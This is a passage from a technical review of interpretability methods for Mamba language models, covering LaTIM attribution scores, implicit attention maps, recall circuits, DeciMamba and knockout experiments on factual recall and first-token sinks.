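with the learned shortcut on the diagonal of $\alpha$. (The preprint's formula starts the sum at position $j+1$, but a causal convolution also passes token $j$ to its own position.) LaTIM collects these numbers for all channels and multiplies them by the output projection. The result, $T_{ij}$, is a vector in the residual stream. For Mamba-2, LaTIM also holds the normalisation divisor fixed.

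In the earlier example of two channels whose weights average to zero, the token's contribution vector is (0, 0.8), so LaTIM gives it a nonzero score.

LaTIM has three main ways to turn the vectors into scores. Suppose two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to an output of (3, 1).

| Score | How it works | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Length of the contribution vector | 4 | 1.41 |
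| ALTI | How much the output shrinks without the contribution, as a share | 1 | 0 |
| ALTI-Logit | Dot product with the predicted word's output vector, here (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

ALTI measures the output's size by the sum of its absolute values. Removing token 1 lowers this sum from 4 to 2, but removing token 2 leaves it at 4, so ALTI gives token 2 no credit. ALTI-Logit gives the opposite ranking because only token 2 supports the predicted word. The full version of ALTI-Logit also traces the scores back through the lower layers, much as rollout does, and adds them over all layers. The other two scores describe one layer at a time.

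### What the SiLU approximation costs

The convolution adds contributions from several tokens before the SiLU activation, but LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's contribution separately. This introduces an error because SiLU is nonlinear. If two neighbouring tokens contribute 2 each, the true result is 3.93, but LaTIM's parts add up to 3.52. If they contribute 2 and −2, the true result is 0, but LaTIM's parts are 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. Pitorro and Treviso also tried Taylor expansions of SiLU around zero, but these gave larger errors.

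To remove the error, they continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model on about a billion tokens of web text while gradually phasing out the activation. They then evaluated it on German-English translation. The alignment error rate compares a map with a reference word alignment (lower is better), and COMET automatically scores translation quality (higher is better).

| Activation | COMET | Alignment error rate | Error, layers 33–48 | Error, layers 17–32 | Error, layers 1–16 |
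|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU, continued training | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| SiLU | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

Removing the activation hardly affected translation quality. It also didn't improve the alignments compared with the model that continued training with SiLU. Either the approximation does little harm, or the alignment error rate is too coarse to detect the harm.

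The whole-block matrix could also remove the error without retraining, because it fixes the logistic factor at its value for the full sum. For 2 and −2, this factor is 0.5, so the parts are 1 and −1, which correctly add up to 0. Multiplying the whole-block matrix by the tokens' values and then applying the output projection would therefore give contribution vectors that add up exactly, apart from biases, for an unmodified model. Neither version credits a token for changing the gates.

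### Copying

For the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso trained 8-layer models with 13 million parameters to repeat strings of 50 tokens. They took the maps from the layer where each model appeared to do the copying, which was layer 4 for Mamba-1 and layer 3 for Mamba-2. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a correct pair of tokens scores higher than an incorrect one, so a random map gets about 0.5. Average precision is high when the correct pairs rank near the top.

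| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 average precision | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, ℓ2 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

LaTIM's lead is small on Mamba-1 and large on Mamba-2. The first two rows are Ali and colleagues' methods, which omit the convolution, the token's value and the output projection. LaTIM adds all three at once, and the comparison includes no maps from the whole-block matrix, so it does not show which addition matters most.

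MambaLRP's AUC is worse than random. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built the method to explain a model's output through all its layers, whereas this test is about pairs of tokens, and most of the other maps come from a single chosen layer. The low score is therefore weak evidence against using MambaLRP to explain outputs.

The reference map is also unusual because it counts three diagonals as correct, so each copied token can be matched to its source or to either of the source's two neighbours. Pitorro and Treviso chose it because their heat maps showed that both models had learned a pattern around the diagonal rather than a one-to-one match. Such a pattern is plausible in a model with short convolutions, but this choice makes the reference depend partly on the maps it is used to test.

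It also penalises precision. In the 50-by-50 block of pairs between the original and the copy, a map could mark only one of the three diagonals, the one containing exactly the right source tokens, and give all other pairs the same score. Its AUC would be about 0.67, well below hidden attention's 0.84. Scoring each diagonal separately would show whether a method found the source or only tokens near it.

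### Translation

For translation, Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters. They used two kinds of reference alignments. People made the first kind, for German-English sentences, and a neural network, AwesomeAlign, made the second, for German-English and French-English sentences. The table gives alignment error rates for the larger models.

| Method | Mamba-1, German, human | Mamba-1, German, automatic | Mamba-1, French, automatic | Mamba-2, German, automatic | Mamba-2, French, automatic |
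|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention, best layer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mamba-Attribution, best layer | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LaTIM ℓ2, best layer | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| LaTIM ALTI, best layer | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| MambaLRP, all layers | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 | – | – |
| LaTIM ALTI-Logit, all layers | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

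LaTIM's single-layer maps agree with the references much better than hidden attention does, for both languages and both model versions. The comparison also uses hidden attention's best layer, so the choice of layer can't explain this gap.

The comparison with MambaLRP is less clear. The 370-million-parameter models have 48 layers, and choosing the best layer after seeing the error rates gives LaTIM an advantage that a method combining all layers doesn't have. With human alignments, MambaLRP comes within 0.03 of LaTIM's best layer without any such choice. LaTIM's all-layer score, ALTI-Logit, is worse than MambaLRP in every column where both have results. A fair comparison would require choosing the layer on one set of sentences and scoring it on another.

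A low error rate also does not prove that the map is faithful. The reference alignment matches words by meaning, but a model may predict an English word mostly from the English words it has already written. A faithful map would then highlight those earlier words and score poorly.

### Retrieval, and maps of wrong answers

In the passkey task from RULER, a set of tests for long texts, the text contains numbers paired with keys, and the model must return the number for one key. Pitorro and Treviso tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was 84.5% to 100% with one key in the text, 55% to 68% with two, and 28% to 60% with four.

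The models favoured the first key. With two keys, the 370-million-parameter model found the right one 65.4% of the time if it came first and 47.3% if it came second. With four keys, the figures were 53.6% for the first position and 26.7% for later ones. The detailed results show that accuracy is higher by 38% and by up to 101% when the right key comes first. The preprint's main text wrongly reports these increases as declines, which is impossible for the 101% figure.

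In one example, the model had to return the number for "itchy-obligation" but gave the number for "determined-consignment". LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers. The hidden attention map highlighted "determined", "number for" and "mentioned", which Pitorro and Treviso call misleading tokens.

In this example, the model returned the other number instead of the correct one, so a faithful map should highlight the number it returned. A test that counts only the correct number would penalise such a map. Scoring the map against the returned number would avoid this problem. The words that hidden attention highlighted may also have helped the model choose a number. Changing those words and rerunning the model would show whether they did.

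In another RULER task, the model has to list the three most frequent made-up words in a text. Mamba-2 did poorly even at 1.4 billion parameters. One word occurred 68 times, and LaTIM gave its first few occurrences much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this falling attention may explain why the model cannot count the words, but they did not test whether it causes the errors. Decay in the scan would by itself produce the opposite pattern, because early tokens decay the most. The preference for early occurrences must therefore come from something else, such as the step sizes or the query-key match.

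### The map of an ideal recall circuit

A synthetic task can provide a stricter standard if researchers know both the right source token and a mechanism that solves the task. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) work out such a mechanism for associative recall, the task of returning the value paired with a given key, and compare it with trained models. They simplify Mamba to one layer with a width-2 convolution and a scan, without decay, activation, gate or normalisation.

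If the model has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, it can solve the task perfectly. At each position, the convolution puts the previous token in one half of the channels and the current token in the other half. The vector $B$ uses the previous token as a key, and $C$ uses the current token as a query. The output projection keeps only the half with the current token. The implicit attention matrix is then

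$$\alpha_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } j-1 \text{ is the same as token } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the sequence A, 6, B, 3, A, the last row is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The final A is the query, and all its weight is on the position of 6 because 6 came right after the first A.

Real models have far fewer coordinates than words, so they must compress each word into a shorter vector. Koren and colleagues compare this to hashing, in which a program stores items under short codes that rarely clash. The vectors of different words are only nearly perpendicular. If the compressed vectors of A and B have a dot product of 0.1, the query A also puts a weight of 0.1 on the 3. A trained model's map should therefore look like the ideal map with some noise.

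Heat maps of simplified models of several sizes fit this prediction, although Koren and colleagues present them side by side without a score. The trained weights are stronger evidence. Many different sets of weights implement the same circuit, so Koren and colleagues multiplied the weights into combined matrices that are identical for all such sets. The non-zero parts of these matrices were almost exactly the ones the circuit needs. When they removed the convolution, recall went from nearly perfect to complete failure.

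The theory also predicts how often the noise causes a wrong answer. For one query, with $N_f$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ words, token vectors of width $d$ and state size $N$, the probability of a correct answer is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, 1,024 words and a state size of 16, doubling the width from 32 to 64 raises the predicted accuracy from 61% to 97%. The trained simplified models followed this curve closely. Models with Mamba's other components followed it too, but only after Koren and colleagues adjusted a constant to fit the results.

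The choice of map also affects the apparent answer in this circuit. Half of the channels carry the previous token, so the last row of the whole-block matrix puts its weight on the first A in those channels and on 6 in the others. The average over channels is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), even though the output projection discards the channels that carry A. LaTIM includes the projection, so it would attribute the output entirely to 6.

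LaTIM's map is perfect if the known answer is the value 6. But the model also depends on the first A, because replacing it with another key would leave the query without a match. The model uses the A to find the 6 and copies the 6, and a contribution vector describes only the copying.

### How far back a model reads

Mamba models do badly on texts much longer than those they saw in training. To find out why, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, use the implicit attention matrix to measure how far back a layer reads. They take the absolute weights in the last row, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the average distance:

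$$\sum_{j\le L}\frac{|\alpha_{Lj}|}{\sum_{k\le L}|\alpha_{Lk}|}\,(L-j).$$

This measure is called the Mamba Mean Distance. For the row (0.4, −0.8, 0) from the three-token example, the rescaled weights are one third, two thirds and zero. The distances are 2, 1 and 0, so the weighted average is 1.33 tokens.

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained language models with 80 million parameters on texts of different lengths and averaged this measure over all channels and layers. The mean distance increased with input length but dropped sharply as a share of that length.

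This can happen because, in the unrolled formula, the first token's weight decays with the sum of all later step sizes. If step sizes average 0.001, a coordinate with a rate of −1 keeps 14% of its content over 2,000 tokens but only about a ten-millionth over 16,000. Ben-Kish and colleagues saw the same collapse in a 130-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned to find a five-digit code in 2,000 tokens of text. The map of layer 17 was dense at that length, but at 16,000 tokens the weights connecting the end of the text to its beginning had almost vanished.

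The collapse does the most damage in layers 16 and 17, which use the most distant tokens. Most other layers handle nearby tokens, so fast decay does them little harm. An average over all layers can hide this difference. The measure also uses weights without values, and it treats each layer separately, although information can travel farther by passing through several layers.

Ben-Kish and colleagues help the model handle longer inputs by discarding tokens before the scan in some of the layers with the largest mean distance. Their method, DeciMamba, keeps the tokens with the largest step sizes. After training on sequences of 2,000 tokens, it increased the longest input in which the model could find the code from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In another test, the models learned to pick the document that matched a query from a set of 11, then had to choose from larger sets.

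| Number of documents | Mamba (%) | DeciMamba (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| 60 | 45.3 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 37.0 |
| 160 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The gains appear on inputs well beyond the training length, as the diagnosis predicts. But discarding tokens also removes distracting content, which could improve retrieval even if reach stays the same. In the recall circuit, for example, each additional pair in the state adds noise.

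The choice of tokens suggests that reach is not the whole explanation. Suppose 2,000 tokens have a step size of 0.005 and 14,000 have a step size of 0.0005, so the step sizes add up to 17. Keeping the 2,000 tokens with the largest step sizes reduces the total to 10, while keeping 2,000 at random reduces it to about 2. Random selection should therefore extend the reach more, but in Ben-Kish and colleagues' experiments, the model predicted text better when they selected tokens by step size. A more direct test would keep every token and multiply all the step sizes in these layers by a constant, so that their total matches that of a text of the training length. If retrieval improved as much as it does with DeciMamba, decay would be the main cause of the failure.

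## Testing maps by cutting connections inside the model

The most direct way to test an entry in the implicit attention matrix is to set it to zero during a run and see whether the prediction changes. This method, called knockout, removes only what one chosen token passes to another in a few chosen layers, so it can test the map of a single layer, whereas masking a token in the input removes its effect in every layer.

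### Knockout in transformers

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how transformers complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". To stop token $q$ from attending to token $k$, they set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. They did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, moved the window through the model, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. The window covered 9 of the 48 layers of GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 layers of GPT-J. For each model they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

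Blocking the last token from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

The cut removes only the direct link between the subject and the last token. If an early layer has already passed information about the subject to "owned", the last token can still get it from there.

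In Mamba, the corresponding intervention sets $\alpha_{qk}$ to zero in every channel of every layer in the window. This subtracts $\alpha_{qk}x_k$ from the scan's output at token $q$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. In a transformer, softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, cutting the first raises the others to 0.73 and 0.27. The transformer's output is therefore still an average of values, whereas Mamba's may become unusually small or large.

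Only the first layer in the window keeps all its original gates. The next layer computes new ones from the changed vector at token $q$.

### Leakage through the convolution

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau object that setting one entry to zero doesn't fully block its token, because the width-4 convolution also copies part of the token's value into the next three scan positions. Suppose each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token. The last token's row then has five entries, and a subject knockout sets the entries for "Beats" and "Music" to zero.

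| Scan position | Tokens mixed into it | Entry in the last row | After the subject knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beats | $\alpha_{51}$ | Zero |
| 2 | Beats, Music | $\alpha_{52}$ | Zero |
| 3 | Beats, Music, is | $\alpha_{53}$ | Unchanged |
| 4 | Beats, Music, is, owned | $\alpha_{54}$ | Unchanged |
| 5 | Music, is, owned, by | $\alpha_{55}$ | Unchanged |

"Beats" still reaches the last token through positions 3 and 4, and "Music" through positions 3, 4 and 5. How much gets through depends on the filter. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the contribution from position $k$, Mamba-2.8B could often still refer to token $k$ in copying and factual recall, though they don't report how often.

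They also considered subtracting the other contributions, but found these hard to calculate because the SiLU activation comes after the convolution. LaTIM handles the same difficulty by approximation.

This makes it hard to divide credit, but a clean cut is still possible. One can remove token $k$'s value before the convolution, recompute the four affected scan inputs, and use the new inputs only in row $q$, with the layer's original gates. This cuts all four routes in that layer and takes little compute, because it changes only one row.

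Sharma and colleagues intervened more broadly, replacing token $k$'s vector before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This cuts token $k$'s connections to all later tokens, not just the last one. In Mamba-1 it also changes the gates at the affected scan positions, because the model computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the convolved values.

They applied this to 700 facts in Mamba-2.8B, in windows of 10 layers. Replacing the tokens outside the subject in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Replacing the subject lowered it most in two places, the early layers and layers 43 to 48. They attribute the first drop to the model combining the tokens of a name, and the second to information about the subject moving to later tokens.

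A separate experiment supports the second reading. They ran the model on a prompt with a different subject and restored the scan's outputs from the original run. This brought back the correct answer mainly at the last token, and layers 43 to 48 were among those with strong effects. But the replacement also alters the tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt, so they make no strong claim about the last token's own role.

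### Cutting the subject from the last token

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the narrower cut, setting individual entries of the scan's matrix to zero across a window of nine layers. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba-7B, and compared the results with GPT-2. Their prompts were 672 statements from CounterFact, a dataset of facts, that all the models completed correctly.

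Cutting the subject entries in the last token's row lowered the probability of the correct answer in all the models, most clearly in the late-intermediate layers. The paper shows the size of the drop only as curves. In maps of individual prompts, the Mamba models were most sensitive to the subject at about 70% of their depth. Layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8B lie between 67% and 75% of its depth, so both interventions place the movement of the subject's information in the same part of the model.

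Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the relation tokens had a large effect in the early-middle layers, whereas Endy and colleagues found that their Mamba models depended on these tokens only in later layers. The difference between the cuts could explain this disagreement. If "owned" first passes its information to "by" through other tokens, blocking "owned" from all later tokens in the early layers does damage that cutting only its direct link to "by" does not.

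In response to the leakage objection, Endy and colleagues say that the simple cut reproduces what researchers see in transformers. This is a good reply for the subject result because leakage through the convolution tends to hide an effect. A drop that appears while some routes remain open is therefore evidence that the cut entries carry something the prediction needs. When a cut has no effect, the reply is poor, because the information may have passed through the open routes.

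A drop could also happen because the cut is unnatural, since such a row never occurs in training. Endy and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that general damage would not be confined to particular layers. That makes general damage less likely, but some layers may be more fragile. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same layers would test this.

### Which channels carry the subject

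The scan keeps its channels separate, so a knockout can also cut a connection in only some of them. Endy and colleagues ranked each layer's channels by their learned decay rates and compared the slowest third with the fastest third. Cutting the subject entries in the slowest third lowered the probability almost as much as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. The pattern held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba.

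Part of this result follows from the formula for the weights. A fast channel can lose nearly all of a token's content within a few steps, and cutting the connection then removes almost nothing. The experiment supports the claim that slow channels carry the subject to the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show that they specialise in facts or subjects. When the researchers cut connections from the relation tokens or the last token instead, fast and slow channels had similar effects, perhaps because the content of nearby tokens has had less time to decay.

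The ranking also leaves out the step size, although a channel with slow rates can forget faster than one with fast rates if its steps are large enough. Endy and colleagues describe this analysis as correlational. A stricter comparison would rank channels by their actual decay on each prompt and remove the same total contribution from both groups.

### How many layers to cut

Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Larger windows produced larger and smoother effects, while smaller ones produced short spikes at particular layers. The drop from cutting the subject occurred at about the same depth at every window size.

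Nine layers are 37.5% of the smallest Mamba but 14% of Mamba-2.8B. Cutting connections across nine layers hurt the small models much more, and they behaved more like the large ones when the window was smaller. Models of different depths should therefore be compared with the same fraction of layers cut, as well as with the same number.

Cutting a connection in only one layer can also fail to show that it matters. In GPT-2, dependence on the first token was barely visible when the cut covered one layer, and it grew as the cut covered more layers. If several layers carry the same information, the model can lose it from any one of them without much harm.

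### A cut that makes the answer almost certain

One knockout had the opposite effect. When Endy and colleagues set the last token's weight on itself to zero in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, regardless of its starting value. By knocking out one layer at a time, they traced this rise to the final layer alone. They call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

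Deleting part of the final layer may have made the model's output more peaked, which seems more likely than improving its knowledge of facts. The model already ranked the correct token first on every chosen prompt, so any change that makes the output more peaked raises that token's probability. For example, if three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by five raises the first probability to 0.993 without changing the order or adding any information.

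The final layer may normally spread probability over several plausible continuations, and the cut may stop it from doing so. If so, the same cut should raise the probability of a wrong answer to nearly 1 on prompts the model gets wrong. Endy and colleagues also tested each model on a separate set of prompts, but the model had answered all of those correctly too.

The anomaly affects how to read the other late cuts. Cutting the relation tokens in late layers of Mamba-1 first lowered the probability and then sharply raised it. Cutting a window near the end of the model may therefore both remove information and sharpen the output, and these effects can cancel. Recording the rank of the correct token and the entropy of the output (how spread out the probabilities are) would help separate the two effects.

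### The first-token sink

Knockout results seem to conflict with the first-token sink that Nguyen and colleagues found in the deeper layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B. Endy and colleagues tested the same model, among others, and found that cutting the connection between the first and last tokens made a significant difference in GPT-2 but not in state space models.

The sink score that Nguyen and colleagues use starts with the average of a column of the matrix:

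$$s_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, 16 in their texts. A channel counts as having a first-token sink if $s_1$ is above 0.3, and a layer's score is the share of its sampled channels that count.

The average keeps the signs of the weights, so positive and negative weights can cancel. A first column of 1, 1, −1 and −1 averages to zero and does not count, although the first token has large weights throughout. A column in which every weight is −0.4 does not count either. The score can therefore miss channels where the first token has a strong negative or mixed effect.

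The score also doesn't rescale the rows. If every weight in a channel is 0.5, the channel counts as a sink even though it weights all tokens equally. Some of the rise with depth could come from weights getting larger overall, but that can't explain all of it, because the first token also scored higher than every other position. Decay alone would give later tokens higher scores. With a decay of 0.9 per step and equal query-key scores of 1, the first column of a 16-token matrix averages 0.51 and the last column 1. The first token's higher score must come from the model's queries, keys or step sizes.

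The heat maps in the same paper show the weights after a softmax, which makes every entry positive and every row sum to one. For example, a softmax turns the row (0.4, −0.8, 0) into (0.51, 0.15, 0.34). Token 2 then looks the least important, even though its raw weight is the largest in absolute value. The sink scores are better evidence than the heat maps because they use the raw weights.

Both findings can be correct, because the score averages weights over all rows, while the knockout measures an effect on one prediction.

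| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The first token has large weights but small values | Measure its contribution after the gate and output projection |
| It affects other tokens, which the last token then reads | Cut the first column in every row |
| It reaches the last token through scan positions 2 to 4 | Remove its value from all four positions |
| Later vectors already point in a similar direction | Measure how far the cut turns the last token's vector |
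| The factual prompts do not need it | Use a task with the answer at the start |

Within a single layer, the first token's effect cannot come from its decay erasing the state, because the state is empty when the token arrives.

The last explanation in the table has some direct support. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked it to complete one of them. The model recalled statements at the beginning and end better than those in the middle. The researchers then found channels that still kept most of their early content at the end of the list, and set the decay in them to zero while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement fell sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

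Setting the decay at step $t$ to zero clears the state, which removes every matrix entry linking a token before $t$ to a token at or after $t$. This cuts much more than a single entry, and it covers a whole statement instead of one token. It shows that Falcon-Mamba can depend on early tokens when they contain the answer. In a CounterFact prompt, by contrast, the answer comes from the model's training, and the first word may be as uninformative as "The". The random channels are a weak control because most had probably kept less of the first statement to begin with.

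### Sinks in the step size

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, look for sinks in the step size instead of the weights. They select heads whose step-size projection is much higher on the marker that begins a text than on ordinary tokens. In Mamba-2 2.7B, about 5% of heads meet this condition. They then set the output of these heads to zero and test whether the model can retrieve a fact from about 1,000 tokens of text. It succeeded in all 30 trials before the cut and in none after it. (A trial counted as a success if the model gave the correct answer a high enough probability.)

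This is consistent with the first-token knockout, because silencing a head removes everything it carries from every token. The experiment shows that the selected heads matter, but not whether the first token's contribution through them matters. The sinks may also be in different places. Jiang and Zhang compared their selection with four other measures of sink behaviour and found overlaps of 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.05.

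Changing the signal used to select the heads affected the loss much less than silencing the heads did. A rise in loss of one nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7. In the two larger Mamba-2 models, removing the input-dependent part of the step size in the selected heads, or replacing it with its median, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In Mamba-1, setting the whole step size to zero raised the loss on tokens near the start, by 1.7 nats in the 2.8B model, but this is a harsher change because it also removes the learned bias.

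Their controls show that a knockout can easily suggest too specific a conclusion. Silencing an equal number of random units left retrieval intact in both Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B. They then silenced units with large step-size projections on all tokens, excluding those that respond specifically to the start marker. This left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 at 1,024 tokens, but reduced it to zero in Mamba-1. With only the random control, the Mamba-1 result would have looked specific to the start marker.

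Selecting heads in Mamba-2 2.7B by highest activation instead gave a second set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were also in the first set. Silencing the second set was at least as damaging. Jiang and Zhang then excluded the shared heads from both sets and silenced the rest of each set separately. Loss on predicting line breaks rose by 6.58 nats for one remainder and 1.68 nats for the other. A successful knockout can therefore identify units that matter without showing that they are the only ones that do, or the most important ones.

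### A procedure for testing a map

The same controls can be adapted to tokens. For a map of the last token's prediction, a knockout test could proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild each layer's output from its matrix, without cutting anything, and check that the model's predictions do not change.
2. Include prompts that the model answers wrongly. Follow the probability of the model's own answer as well as the correct one, and state whether each text begins with a special marker.
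3. Cut the tokens that the map ranks highest from the last token's row, then the same number of tokens that it ranks lowest. Repeat this at different depths and with several window sizes.
4. Repeat the cuts with the routes through the convolution closed. The difference between the two versions measures the leakage.
5. Cut many random sets of the same number of tokens at similar distances from the end. Also cut tokens that the map ranks low but whose contributions are about as large as those of the highest-ranked tokens.
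6. Replace each contribution with its average over other texts instead of zero. If the effect disappears, the model was probably reacting to an unusual output, not to the loss of that token's content.
7. Record the rank of the answer and the entropy of the output, so that sharpening doesn't look like better recall.
8. Make a second map by a different method, and separately cut the tokens that only one of the maps selects. If both cuts matter, neither map has found all the important connections.
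9. Replace the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tokens in the input and run the whole model again. If replacing a token has a large effect but knocking it out has none, it probably acts through the gates or through other tokens.

A map from attention rollout also counts indirect routes between tokens, so it needs a wider cut in step 3. The test should cut the connections from each chosen token to every later token in all the layers the map covers.
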